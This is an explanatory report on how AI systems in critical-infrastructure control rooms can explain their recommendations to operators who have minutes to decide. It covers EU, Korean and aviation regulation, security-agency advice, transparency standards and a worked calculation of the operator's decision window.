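# Explaining AI decisions to the operators of critical infrastructure when there are minutes to decide

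## AI advice in control rooms and decisions made in minutes

Critical infrastructure consists of systems such as transport, telecommunications, energy and water, whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. Operators, meaning the people on duty in control rooms, run these systems around the clock. Some now work with artificial intelligence (AI) that forecasts trouble, proposes remedies or carries them out. An explanation is information that lets a person understand why an AI system produced a particular output, or how it generally behaves. Its usefulness to operators depends heavily on how long they have to read it.

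Take an overloaded power line. Too much current heats the line, the metal expands, and if nobody relieves it, protective equipment disconnects it automatically. The current then moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe an AI assistant that would recommend remedies to the operator. Every such decision has what they call a "Last Time To Decide", after which no remedy can take effect soon enough. Suppose that moment is twelve minutes away, and the assistant recommends a switching operation that would send part of the current along another path. Before she acts, the operator has to settle several things:

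- whether the overload is real and still growing, or comes from a bad measurement or a poor forecast;
- whether the switching equipment is available, since some of it needs a pause between operations;
- whether the new path will overload another line, either at once or if one more part of the grid fails;
- whether something outside the assistant's data, such as a maintenance crew or a fire near the line, rules the operation out;
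- whether another remedy, such as drawing on a battery, would do the job with less risk.

Explaining why the assistant chose this operation could help with the first point, because it might reveal that the recommendation was based on a single faulty meter. It would not help with the maintenance crew, because the assistant never had information about the crew.

Here, a "minute-scale decision" means a choice like this one, with roughly one minute to one hour between the first sign of a problem and the last moment to act. These limits are a working convention.

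### What control rooms do and where AI comes in

Control-room staff monitor a network, try to anticipate problems and intervene when they occur. Grid engineers change how lines connect, shift generation between plants or limit consumption. Train dispatchers change a train's speed, path or platform, and in a dense network a local change can delay trains far away. Air traffic supervisors split and merge sectors, the blocks of airspace that controllers handle, as traffic and staffing change. Telecommunications engineers sort alarms and move traffic around failed equipment. Road traffic operators close lanes and set variable speed limits.

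Much of this work still involves little AI. According to Mussi and colleagues, grid engineers mostly explore remedies by hand and check them in simulations, and airspace supervisors have no integrated tool for deciding how to divide sectors.

AI can take three roles in a control room. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) treats a prediction as an AI system's primary output, which recommendations, decisions and actions may follow. A system that only *informs* stops early in that sequence. It forecasts an overload or directs attention to the part of the network that matters, and the operator works out what to do. A system that *recommends* proposes one or more courses of action, which the operator can take, change or refuse. A system that *acts under supervision* carries out its own choices while a person watches and can intervene.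 Some railways are exploring this last role for rescheduling. The software detects a conflict, picks a solution and executes it, and supervisors adjust the priorities and delay thresholds it uses.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes similar distinctions in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. They depend on who makes a decision and who carries it out.

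- At Level 1 the human does both, with AI supplying information (1A) or help in choosing (1B).
- At Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions, but the human keeps full oversight and can override it at any time.
- At Level 3 the system has full authority, either with a human monitoring remotely (3A) or with no human involved (3B).

The 2024 guidance stopped at Level 2. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue for comment that extends it to Level 3.

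What operators need from an explanation depends on whether the AI recommends actions or takes them. If it recommends, nothing happens until the operator agrees, so she has a natural moment to read the reasons. An AI that acts will go ahead unless she intervenes, and she has no cause to ask why until she notices that something is wrong. EASA (2026) warns, in a paper prepared for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Mussi and colleagues go further and treat how far humans can feasibly oversee such systems as an open question.

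### Decisions faster and slower than minutes

Minute-scale decisions lie between automatic loops that nobody can interrupt and plans that people can study at leisure.

| Time available | Transport example | Telecommunications example | What an explanation can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Train protection equipment brakes a train that exceeds its permitted speed | A 4G base station allots radio capacity to phones about every millisecond | Help engineers and investigators afterwards |
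| About a minute to an hour | A dispatcher reroutes trains around a failed signal | An engineer decides where to send traffic after a cable break | Change the operator's decision, if she can absorb it in time |
| Hours to days | Planners spread flights across the available airspace | Planners schedule a software upgrade for a quiet night | Give planners something to examine and dispute |

In the fastest control loops, safety has to come from the equipment itself. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, gives the example of the Copenhagen metro, where automatic control of train speed belongs to the highest safety class, which tolerates fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation. According to the paper, the typical accuracy target for AI models is 80 to 99 per cent. The two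 figures measure different things (dangerous failures per hour and the share of correct outputs), but the gap is so wide that railways do not currently use AI for safety-critical functions. A good explanation would not narrow the gap, because the train would brake or fail to brake before anyone could read it.

AI advice is easier to check when it is used for planning. Air traffic planners optimise the distribution of flights and the assignment of controllers up to seven days ahead, which gives people ample time to review the software's recommendations, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025). GridOptions, one of the first AI decision tools in a working grid control room, is also closer to planning. It proposes ways to prevent overloads over a 24-hour forecast horizon, so experience with it does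 not transfer directly to an operator with twelve minutes to decide.

Decisions made in minutes are not sharply separated from those made over hours. According to Mussi and colleagues, a railway accident or technical failure often demands a decision within minutes, whereas a temporary obstruction may leave anything from minutes to a few hours. The time available can also vary within one kind of event. When the military reserves a block of airspace in advance, supervisors can redraw the sectors an hour or two ahead, but when it does so at the last moment they have minutes. Anyone who specifies an explanation should state the number of minutes rather than rely on a term like "pre-tactical", which Mussi and colleagues use for decisions up to one or two hours ahead and Leyli-abadi and colleagues use for hours to days.

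### Explanation, transparency and interpretability

The ISO/IEC 22989 standard, as Lefebvre Renard and colleagues quote it, defines explainability as a system's ability to convey the "important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way people can understand. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, uses the same wording and adds that explainability answers the question "why" without arguing that the system's decision was the best one. The grid assistant could therefore meet the definition by naming the measurements behind its recommendation, even if the recommendation was bad.

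EASA's definition goes further, requiring information that is reliable and relevant as well as understandable, with the appropriate level of detail and timing. EASA calls the version meant for people such as pilots and controllers *operational explainability*. Timing is most of the problem when a decision must be made in minutes, and it is missing from the agency's otherwise almost identical description of the version for developers and investigators.

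*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares earlier definitions and defines an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to a person's understanding. Under this definition, a full description of an explanation has to state what it explains, to which group of people, in what context and for what goal. The requirement "The system shall explain its recommendations" leaves nearly all of that open. A more complete requirement would be "The system shall show a dispatcher which train conflict caused the proposed rerouting, so that she can check that the conflict is real."

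Transparency means showing what the system perceives, intends and predicts, whether or not anyone explains its inner workings. A map that marks the overloaded line, the planned switching operation and the expected flows afterwards is transparent in this sense, even if people cannot follow how the model behind it works. According to slides from a human-factors meeting, which the US National Academies (2019) posted, explainability often concerns past events and the "why", while transparency is real-time and part of the operator's display. Mussi and colleagues likewise distinguish justifying what a system did from showing the current state of the process.

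Interpretability has the least settled meaning of these words. In its most useful sense, it describes a model that people can follow directly, such as a short decision tree, without a separate method to explain it. Leue and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a system's ability to provide meaning in understandable terms. A definition proposed on the AI Standards Hub, a British forum on AI standards, concerns how easily a person can understand the system's aims and reasons "in a timely manner". In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), a study with controllers, interpretability is about whether they can make sense of an AI agent's plan. Two suppliers who both promise "interpretable AI" may therefore be offering different things.

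### One output or general behaviour

Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers one output, while a *global* explanation covers how the model behaves across many cases. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give railway examples of both. One model uses nine pieces of information to predict whether a passenger will choose an express or a local train, and a global explanation shows that longer trips generally push its prediction towards the express. Another model recognises trains in photographs, and a local explanation highlights the part of one image that most influenced the result, in this case the wheel assembly.

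An operator facing an alarm needs a local explanation, one that covers the specific decision in front of her. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends local explanations for checking such decisions. They help the operator reconcile an unexpected proposal with her own view. Even when the system proposes exactly what she expected, seeing how it got there can guard against overconfidence and against settling too early on one solution. This second use is easy to neglect because an operator who agrees with the system has no obvious reason to ask for an explanation.

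Global explanations belong mainly in training and quieter hours. A dispatcher who has learned that a rescheduling tool handles freight trains poorly can use that knowledge in the next disruption without an on-screen reminder.

### Who else needs explanations

Operators are only one audience. EASA lists four groups, and their needs differ enough that one explanation rarely serves them all.

- **Developers**, such as engineers and data scientists, look for links between inputs and outputs, for bias in the data and for the conditions in which the model breaks down.
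- **Certifiers** need evidence on which to approve a system and oversee it.
- **Operational users**, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, want to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has just done.
- **Investigators and maintenance staff** reconstruct what happened after an incident, for which the system must have recorded the right data at the time.

Everyone except operational users wants detailed information about how a system works inside, and they usually have days or months to study it. Mussi and colleagues also include managers and clients, who have to decide whether to use a system at all. The risk is that a company builds tools for its engineers and then gives its operators the same charts. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) discusses this problem in air traffic control, where developers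 need information about data and model internals, but controllers need reasons in the terms of their own profession.

### Do operators need explanations at all?

Researchers have not settled whether operators need AI systems to explain their advice. EASA regards explainability as a key property of any safety-related AI system. Many researchers start from the same premise, although the title of one study of air traffic controllers, *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), treats the need as an open question. Others hold that operators instead need reliable systems and a way to preview what a proposed action will do. People already depend on train protection equipment that gives no explanations, and grid engineers test a remedy by simulating it rather than relying on a colleague's reasons for it.

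Some evidence suggests that operators can understand an AI assistant and still ignore it. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), seafarers who had worked with an AI assistant gave its output an average of 4.1 out of 5 for ease of understanding, but a median of 2 when asked whether it would change their decision. This supports the sceptics less than it appears to, because the seafarers may have already reached the same decision as the assistant, and a questionnaire about attitudes does not measure whether anyone decided better or worse.

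Several researchers want to redesign explanations rather than drop them. Clancey (2019) objected that a US defence research programme on explainable AI treated explanation as a separate module. He argued that what counts as explainable depends on what the person is doing, including whether she is controlling something in real time. Mussi and colleagues think simple explanations often fall short because operators have to trust them blindly, and would let operators explore the system's options for themselves. GridOptions partly does this by showing the advantages and disadvantages of several plans. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect that to reduce both excessive and insufficient reliance on the tool, but they present this as a design rationale and report no trial.

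Much of the disagreement is about which errors the operator should catch. If a faulty meter leads the grid assistant to recommend a bad plan, a simulation that uses the same meter will not reveal the problem, and the operator can notice it only if the inputs are displayed. If the inputs are sound but the plan overloads a neighbouring line, the simulation will show the overload, and a list of influential inputs probably will not. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes a requirement that decision aids give both their reasons and the consequences of possible actions, and another that they alert the operator when they cannot handle a problem. An operator with an hour to decide can use all of this information, but if she has only two minutes, the designer has to choose what she sees first.

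## Which explanations laws and safety regulators require

The law partly determines what designers must show the operator. In the European Union, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its strictest duties short of a ban on "high-risk" AI systems, and several of those duties concern what the people overseeing a system must be able to understand. The Act is binding, but much of the other material on the subject is guidance, which is compulsory only if a contract or a later law makes it so. This guidance includes the European Commission's guidelines on the Act, EASA's concept papers, security agencies' advice and the international standards.

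### Is the system high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the EU AI Act. Annex III lists uses of AI, and its point 2 covers safety components used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Air traffic and railways are covered instead through Annex I, which lists existing EU product laws. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must pass a conformity assessment by an outside body under one of those laws.

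The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads both annexes. The Act's own requirements apply to products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and radio equipment. Section B lists transport laws, including those on civil aviation and rail interoperability (the common technical rules that let trains run across borders). The Commission notes that only Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109 and Article 112 of the Act apply to products covered by Section B.

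The Act's duties on logs, transparency and human oversight therefore do not directly bind the maker of an aviation or railway product. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law, and Article 106 amends the rail interoperability directive, so that lawmakers must take the Act's technical requirements into account when they write new rules in those fields.

A train dispatcher's rescheduling tool may well not count as high-risk. The Commission's railway example is an onboard AI system that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments. If separate signalling equipment keeps trains apart whatever the dispatcher's tool proposes, the tool has no obvious safety function.

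A high-risk system remains high-risk even when a person is in charge. Under the draft guidelines, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and the duty of human oversight follows from that classification. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. In its briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a network does more than preparatory work.

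### What counts as a safety component

Article 3(14) of the Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. For critical infrastructure, the European Commission proposes something narrower. The system has to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly, by doing at least one of these things:

- detecting situations that may lead directly to injury or damage;
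- detecting a need for maintenance that would become dangerous if nobody met it;
- preventing harm, for instance by blocking a start-up when equipment behaves abnormally;
- controlling or limiting harm;
- reducing the consequences, for instance by triggering a safe stop;
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function.

The definition excludes software that only informs, supports, organises or optimises, as well as software used solely for cybersecurity. Assessors should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm anyway.

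The draft adds that point 2 applies only if a member state has identified the organisation using the system as a "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on keeping essential services running. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one network company but not at another. Suppliers may not know which customers are critical entities, since companies need not disclose their status. The Commission says a critical entity can demand a compliant system in its purchase contract without giving the reason.

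### Three systems under the draft guidelines

The Commission lists an AI system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights as high-risk, provided the road authority or operator is a critical entity. It excludes an analytics platform that studies traffic flow but triggers no changes. The reasoning is less clear than the outcome, because signal installations commonly contain separate hardware that prevents conflicting green lights, and assessors are supposed to take that kind of backup into account.

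A network energy saver switches off part of a mobile network's radio equipment when few people are using it. The Commission's draft places network optimisation and load prediction outside point 2 of Annex III because they have no direct safety function, so the energy saver is not high-risk under that point. A saver built into a base station needs a separate check under Annex I, which covers radio equipment. A bad decision by the saver could still leave people unable to call an ambulance, but the draft's test is about the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which switching off equipment does not damage. The engineer supervising the saver may well need explanations, but the high-risk rules will not oblige the supplier to provide them.

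The grid assistant with twelve minutes to spare is much harder to classify, because the Commission's examples support either classification. The high-risk examples include AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures. The examples that are not high-risk include AI that predicts outages and warns the control centre, where an operator can then switch loads. The Commission excludes this AI because the warning is one precaution among several, the system does not act by itself, and a false warning causes no outage.

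Those reasons apply better to a system that issues warnings than to one that recommends actions. A false alarm may be harmless, but a recommended switching operation can overload another line if the operator carries it out. The argument that the system does not act by itself is also hard to reconcile with the principle that human involvement has no effect on classification. Elsewhere the draft treats similar facts in opposite ways. It classifies a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as a safety component even though the bridge can be managed without it, but excludes a predictive maintenance system partly because the road network can function without it.

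An advisory system that issues warnings and proposes actions while independent protective equipment remains in place probably falls outside point 2, but it probably falls inside if its documentation says it supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown. Suppliers cannot avoid point 2 by selling the forecast and the recommendation as separate modules, because the Commission would assess the combined configuration. They could, however, influence the result by how they word the intended purpose. A network company that does not want its operators' explanations to depend on that wording can write the Act's requirements into the contract.

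These classifications may change because the guidelines are not final. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Its page of infrastructure examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, still refers readers to the draft. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects regulators to use it as their starting point, so a company that departs from it will need to keep written reasons.

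### Who is owed an explanation

Article 86 of the Act gives people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems the right to ask the organisation that made the decision what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right excludes systems under Annex III point 2, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026. It also excludes systems that are high-risk only through Annex I, because the article covers only Annex III. People whose street loses power after an operator follows advice from either kind of system therefore cannot use Article 86 to get an explanation.

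That leaves the *deployer*, the AI Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system, and the people it assigns to oversee the system. In a control room, these are the network company and its operators. The Act's infrastructure duties mainly serve the people supervising the system, though the public may have rights under other laws, such as data protection law.

### What the Act requires the operator to receive

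Four articles contain most of the explanation requirements. In them, the *provider* is the company that develops the system or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor how the system operates.
- **Article 13** requires a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.
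- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively while the system is in use. So far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too readily, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.
- **Article 26** concerns the deployer. The network company must follow the instructions, choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

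Article 14 is the most useful of these for someone specifying an operator's display, because it describes what a person must be able to do. For the grid assistant, "interpret its output correctly" could mean that the engineer can see which line the forecast concerns and which measurements support it. Being able to reject the output helps her little unless she can do so while there is still time to act and has another remedy available.

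None of the articles requires a separate reason for every output, though. Article 13 requires information about a system's ability to explain its outputs only if the system has that ability. Under Article 14, operators can interpret outputs using training, instructions and displays as well as explanations of single decisions. The articles also set no deadline for providing an explanation. For some systems, a supplier could reasonably argue that a good manual and a clear display are enough to comply.

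Article 12 requires logging of events that help people trace how the system functioned, but it does not expressly require a copy of the explanation on the operator's screen. Without one, investigators may know what the system recommended but not what the operator was told about it. A sensible specification would require a record of the inputs, the model version, the recommendation, the explanation, when each appeared and what the operator did next. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short, since an accident investigation can easily last longer.

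### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I. Even after the later date, Articles 12 to 14 will not apply directly to aviation and rail products in Section B, and their operators will still depend on sector rules.

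The Annex III requirements were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. Legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are fixed even if the standards are late, so companies should not count on another extension. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the Act's core requirements are unchanged.

A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems used by public authorities are an exception, with a deadline of 2 August 2030 according to McCann FitzGerald. A private grid company that installs an AI adviser in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet Articles 13 and 14 for that system, while a city that installs an AI signal controller in the same month would have until 2030. This gap gives buyers a good reason to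 put the requirements in their contracts now.

### South Korea's duty to explain results

South Korea also has a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. It classes an AI system as "high-impact" if the system is used in certain fields, including energy supply, drinking water and transport systems, and could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The Korean definition does not require the AI itself to protect the physical infrastructure, a requirement that may exclude the grid assistant from the European rules.

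The Korean Act requires companies that provide high-impact AI to plan how to explain, as far as is technically feasible, the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data. This comes closer than the EU articles to requiring reasons for a result, so it gives more support to an operator who wants to know why the system recommended a plan. The Act also states, as a general principle, that affected people should be able to obtain a clear and meaningful explanation, with no exception for infrastructure. It requires human oversight too, but Article 14 of the EU Act is more specific about what the overseer must be able to do, including stopping the system.

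### Aviation: detailed objectives, but not yet rules

EASA has gone further than the AI Act in describing what operators need. The second issue of its concept paper, from 2024, is guidance, and EASA says it is neither definitive nor detailed. It can still have practical force, because EASA may refer to it when setting conditions for an individual certification project.

The paper's objectives depend partly on the AI's level. Besides Levels 1 to 3, EASA has a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information but has no direct contact with end users and no link to decision-making.

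The concept paper's objectives for operational explainability apply to the applicant, the company seeking approval. For each output that matters to the operator's task, the applicant should establish whether the operator needs an explanation. Any explanation should be clear and help her judge whether the decision or action is appropriate. The amount of detail should suit the task, the situation and her expertise. Two further objectives cover timing and explanations on request.

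Under objective EXP-17, the applicant should also make sure that the explanation is valid. An explanation can be clear and relevant but still wrong about the output it accompanies. If the grid assistant attributed its recommendation to one meter when the model had relied on another, the engineer would check the wrong equipment and be falsely reassured.

Under objectives EXP-18 and EXP-19, training and instructions should prepare operators for warnings that the system is outside the conditions it was designed for or that its confidence is low. Operators should also learn of unsafe operating conditions early enough to correct them. When an operator has only minutes to decide, such a warning may be more useful than an explanation of the model's reasoning, because it helps her judge whether to consider that reasoning at all.

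In the 2024 paper, EASA expected to restrict machine learning in components that need the highest levels of safety assurance, so a good explanation alone would not have been enough to allow AI in them. The paper also did not cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Developers often use this technique for advisers that plan a series of actions. EASA added reinforcement learning in the draft third issue, on which it took comments until 12 August 2026.

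EASA began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice turned much of the earlier thinking into proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that its subjects include assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven AI. The proposed framework is generic. A second proposal was due in 2026 to incorporate it into the regulations for each field of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (2025).

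In September 2026, EASA presented an overview of its AI work to Asia-Pacific authorities. The overview lists NPA 2025-07 and the draft third issue of the concept paper, but not that second proposal. Air traffic organisations therefore have proposed specifications and fairly detailed guidance to work from, alongside the aviation safety law that already governs their equipment.

The September paper also sets out the principle that a tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. The tool does need qualification if people rely on its output in a safety-related activity without such a check. An explanation generated by the same AI system would hardly count as independent, so a supplier should not present it as a substitute for verification.

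### Security agencies' advice on operational technology

Operational technology means the computers and equipment that control physical processes, such as pumps, switches and signals. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre wrote voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology, with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance also covers systems that the EU draft would leave outside the high-risk class, including those used for predictive maintenance.

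The agencies treat a lack of explainability as a practical risk because staff who cannot tell how a model reached its output take longer to diagnose faults and restore service. They advise operators to ask for outputs with clear documentation of how the system reached its decision. They also advise that staff learn to check the AI by other means, such as a second sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, and know what to do if the output proves wrong. Such a check would catch the faulty meter in the grid example, while a faithful explanation might only repeat the meter's wrong reading.

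CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend exploring interpretable models and similar tools where possible, but point out that most explainable-AI tools are intended for developers. They consider it an open question whether these techniques are adequate for operational technology. They also advise that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these environments, because such models can produce plausible but false information.

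The agencies' advice on oversight depends on whether the AI controls equipment. If it only makes recommendations, these can go through the company's normal process for approving changes. If it acts directly on equipment, problems can grow before the operator notices them, so the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to force a human decision. They also advise that logs identify the AI system separately from people and ordinary machines, and record inputs, outputs and times. This logging advice is more specific than Article 12, but it is voluntary.

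### General standards

The agencies complain that international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than operational technology. Two general standards still help with specifying explanations, and neither is binding by itself. (Telecommunications has standards of its own.)

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) is a technical specification on explainability for machine-learning models and AI systems. It describes what different groups want from explanations, which methods can meet those aims, and at what stage of a system's life each method applies. A buyer can use it to ask a supplier why a particular method suits an operator rather than a data scientist. It is a guide to objectives and approaches, so a supplier's claim to have followed it does not show that an operator will understand the explanations.

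IEEE 7001 (2021), on the transparency of autonomous systems, is easier to turn into a requirement, because it defines levels that an assessor can test. It has separate scales for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, the scale rises roughly as follows:

| Level | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | Information about how the system works and how to use it |
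| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | On request, a brief and immediate explanation of what the system has just done |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what the system would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and circumstances |

A control-room buyer could reasonably ask for Level 3 from a system that acts under supervision. Level 4 better suits a system that only gives advice, because the engineer can ask what it would recommend if another line failed. Level 5's continuous explanation would compete with alarms and telephone calls for the operator's attention, so it is not automatically best. The scale doesn't define "immediate" in seconds, so the buyer has to decide based on how much of the twelve minutes the operator has.

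## How long the operator has, and when to explain

A requirement for an "immediate" explanation means little until someone has worked out how much time the operator can spend on it. This is usually far less than the time before the deadline, because computation, carrying out the action and her other work also take time. It is also easy to base the calculation on the wrong time limit.

### Three clocks

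Engineers may describe an AI adviser with three durations. The figures below for the grid assistant are invented.

| Clock | Grid assistant | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Update interval: how often the system recalculates | 30 seconds | How fresh the advice is |
| Time to the deadline: how long until action is impossible | 12 minutes | How much the operator can read and check |
| Duration of effects: how long the results of the action last | 3 hours, until demand falls | How much a wrong choice costs |

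An operator can have minutes to decide even when the system recalculates every 30 seconds. For example, an air traffic tool may refresh its list of conflicts twice a minute but predict them well in advance. A designer who mistakes the update interval for the deadline will leave out explanations that the operator had time to use. Designers may also confuse the deadline with how long the decision's effects will last, and give an operator who has twelve minutes a report written for planners.

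The mathematical models behind many AI advisers do not include the operator's deadline. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) models network operation as a Markov decision process. At each step *t*, the software observes the state of the network, chooses an action and receives a reward. It tries to maximise the expected total reward over *H* steps. A semi-Markov decision process adds actions that run for several steps, during which the software cannot choose again. It gives the probability *P*(*s′*, *t′* | *s*, *a*, *t*) that action *a*, begun in state *s* at step *t*, ends in state *s′* at step *t′*. The steps correspond to the update interval, and *t′* − *t* is how long the action runs. Neither model includes the time by which the operator must answer, so the designer has to add it.

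How long a remedy's effects last matters most when the deadline is short. If an operator has little time to check a remedy that will last three hours, she may do better to choose one she can undo. She can stop drawing on a battery at any time, whereas some switching equipment needs a pause before it can operate again.

### Calculating the decision window

The decision window is the time the operator has left to read, judge and choose:

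decision window = time to deadline − computing − carrying out the action − other duties

The operator's time is counted from when the system detects the problem. If it is counted from the first physical sign of trouble instead, the time taken to detect the problem must also be subtracted. Computing time includes the time to produce the explanation, if that takes a separate calculation. "Other duties" means work the operator cannot set aside.

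In a hypothetical railway case, a freight train is six minutes from a junction, where it will block an express train unless the dispatcher sends it along another track.

| Item | Minutes and seconds |
|---|---|
| Time until the train reaches the junction | 6:00 |
| Computing the recommendation | −0:30 |
| Setting the new route and informing the driver | −1:30 |
| Other duties, here a call about a broken-down train | −2:30 |
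| **Decision window** | **1:30** |

Of the six minutes, the dispatcher has only 90 seconds to consider recommendations. The dispatcher takes 20 seconds to read a recommendation and its explanation, 35 to check them against the track display and 20 to choose. That is 75 seconds, so there is time for one recommendation but not for two at once, which would take 150 seconds.

Having a colleague take the telephone call gains the dispatcher more time than shortening the explanation. It extends the window from 1:30 to 4:00, while cutting the text in half saves perhaps ten seconds. Faster computing also helps. If the software needed two minutes instead of thirty seconds, the dispatcher would have no window at all. Speed is one of the better arguments for AI in control rooms. According to Mussi and colleagues, conventional optimisation tools may be too slow when a grid operator can combine many remedies,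 while a trained AI model can answer quickly and leave the operator time for a thorough analysis with other tools. The argument fails if the explanation takes as long to compute as the old software took to run.

Some deadlines already allow for the time needed to carry out the action. The grid operator's twelve minutes end at the "Last Time To Decide", so subtracting the switching time would count it twice. A specification should make clear whether its deadline is for deciding or for completing the action.

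EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask whether the role expected of the human is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". A simple way to find out is to calculate the operator's window for both. If the window is zero or negative in abnormal operations, the operator cannot oversee the AI's decisions under those conditions, however good the explanation is.

### Averages that hide the worst case

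The 90 seconds in the railway example come from a single evening. Suppose the company reviews ten similar disruptions and finds a window of 120 seconds in six of them and 45 seconds in the other four. The average is still 90 seconds, more than the 75 the dispatcher needs, but she would have run out of time in four of the ten.

Nuclear safety analysts face the same problem when they judge whether a control-room crew can finish a task in time. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, explain that analysts find the time required through walkthroughs, feasibility studies, recorded training exercises and interviews with experienced operators. They then typically reduce it to one figure, such as the mean, the maximum or the 95th percentile. A single figure can conceal how much crews and plant conditions differ. The US Nuclear Regulatory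 Commission (NRC) has therefore funded research into the probability that an operator needs more time than she has. One of its methods, which Jefferson and colleagues build on, uses the full spread of both times and adds two probabilities:

probability of error = P(time required > time available) + P(cognitive error)

Applying this to the dispatcher shows the effect of a longer explanation. Suppose her window averages 90 seconds with a standard deviation of 30, the time she needs averages 75 seconds with a standard deviation of 20, and the two are independent and normally distributed. She then runs out of time in about 34 per cent of cases. An explanation that takes 15 seconds longer to read raises this to 50 per cent. It may also lower the second probability by helping her notice a bad recommendation, but it would have to prevent misjudgements in 16 per cent of cases to offset the added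 cases in which she runs out of time. The true figures are probably worse, because a busy night tends to both shorten the window and slow her reading.

A railway can collect completion times the way the nuclear industry does, though it cannot reuse the nuclear times themselves. Jefferson and colleagues started with a large set of times recorded in simulated accidents, and planned for analysts to adjust the resulting distribution to the conditions of a particular task. Another NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. Coordination is easy to forget, but a dispatcher who wants to send a train across a regional boundary may have to telephone the neighbouring control centre first, and the call uses some of the same six minutes.

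A company can then base its requirement on the short windows. For example, it could require that the dispatcher can read, check and answer within the available time in 95 per cent of recorded disruptions, which an assessor can test. A requirement based on the average window would allow a design that fails regularly.

### When to give the explanation

EASA covers timing in two objectives on pages 104 and 105 of the second issue of its concept paper. Under EXP-15, the applicant should define when the explanation will be available, considering how time-critical the situation is, what the user needs and the effect on the operation. Under EXP-16, the user should be able to get an explanation, or more detail about one, on request.

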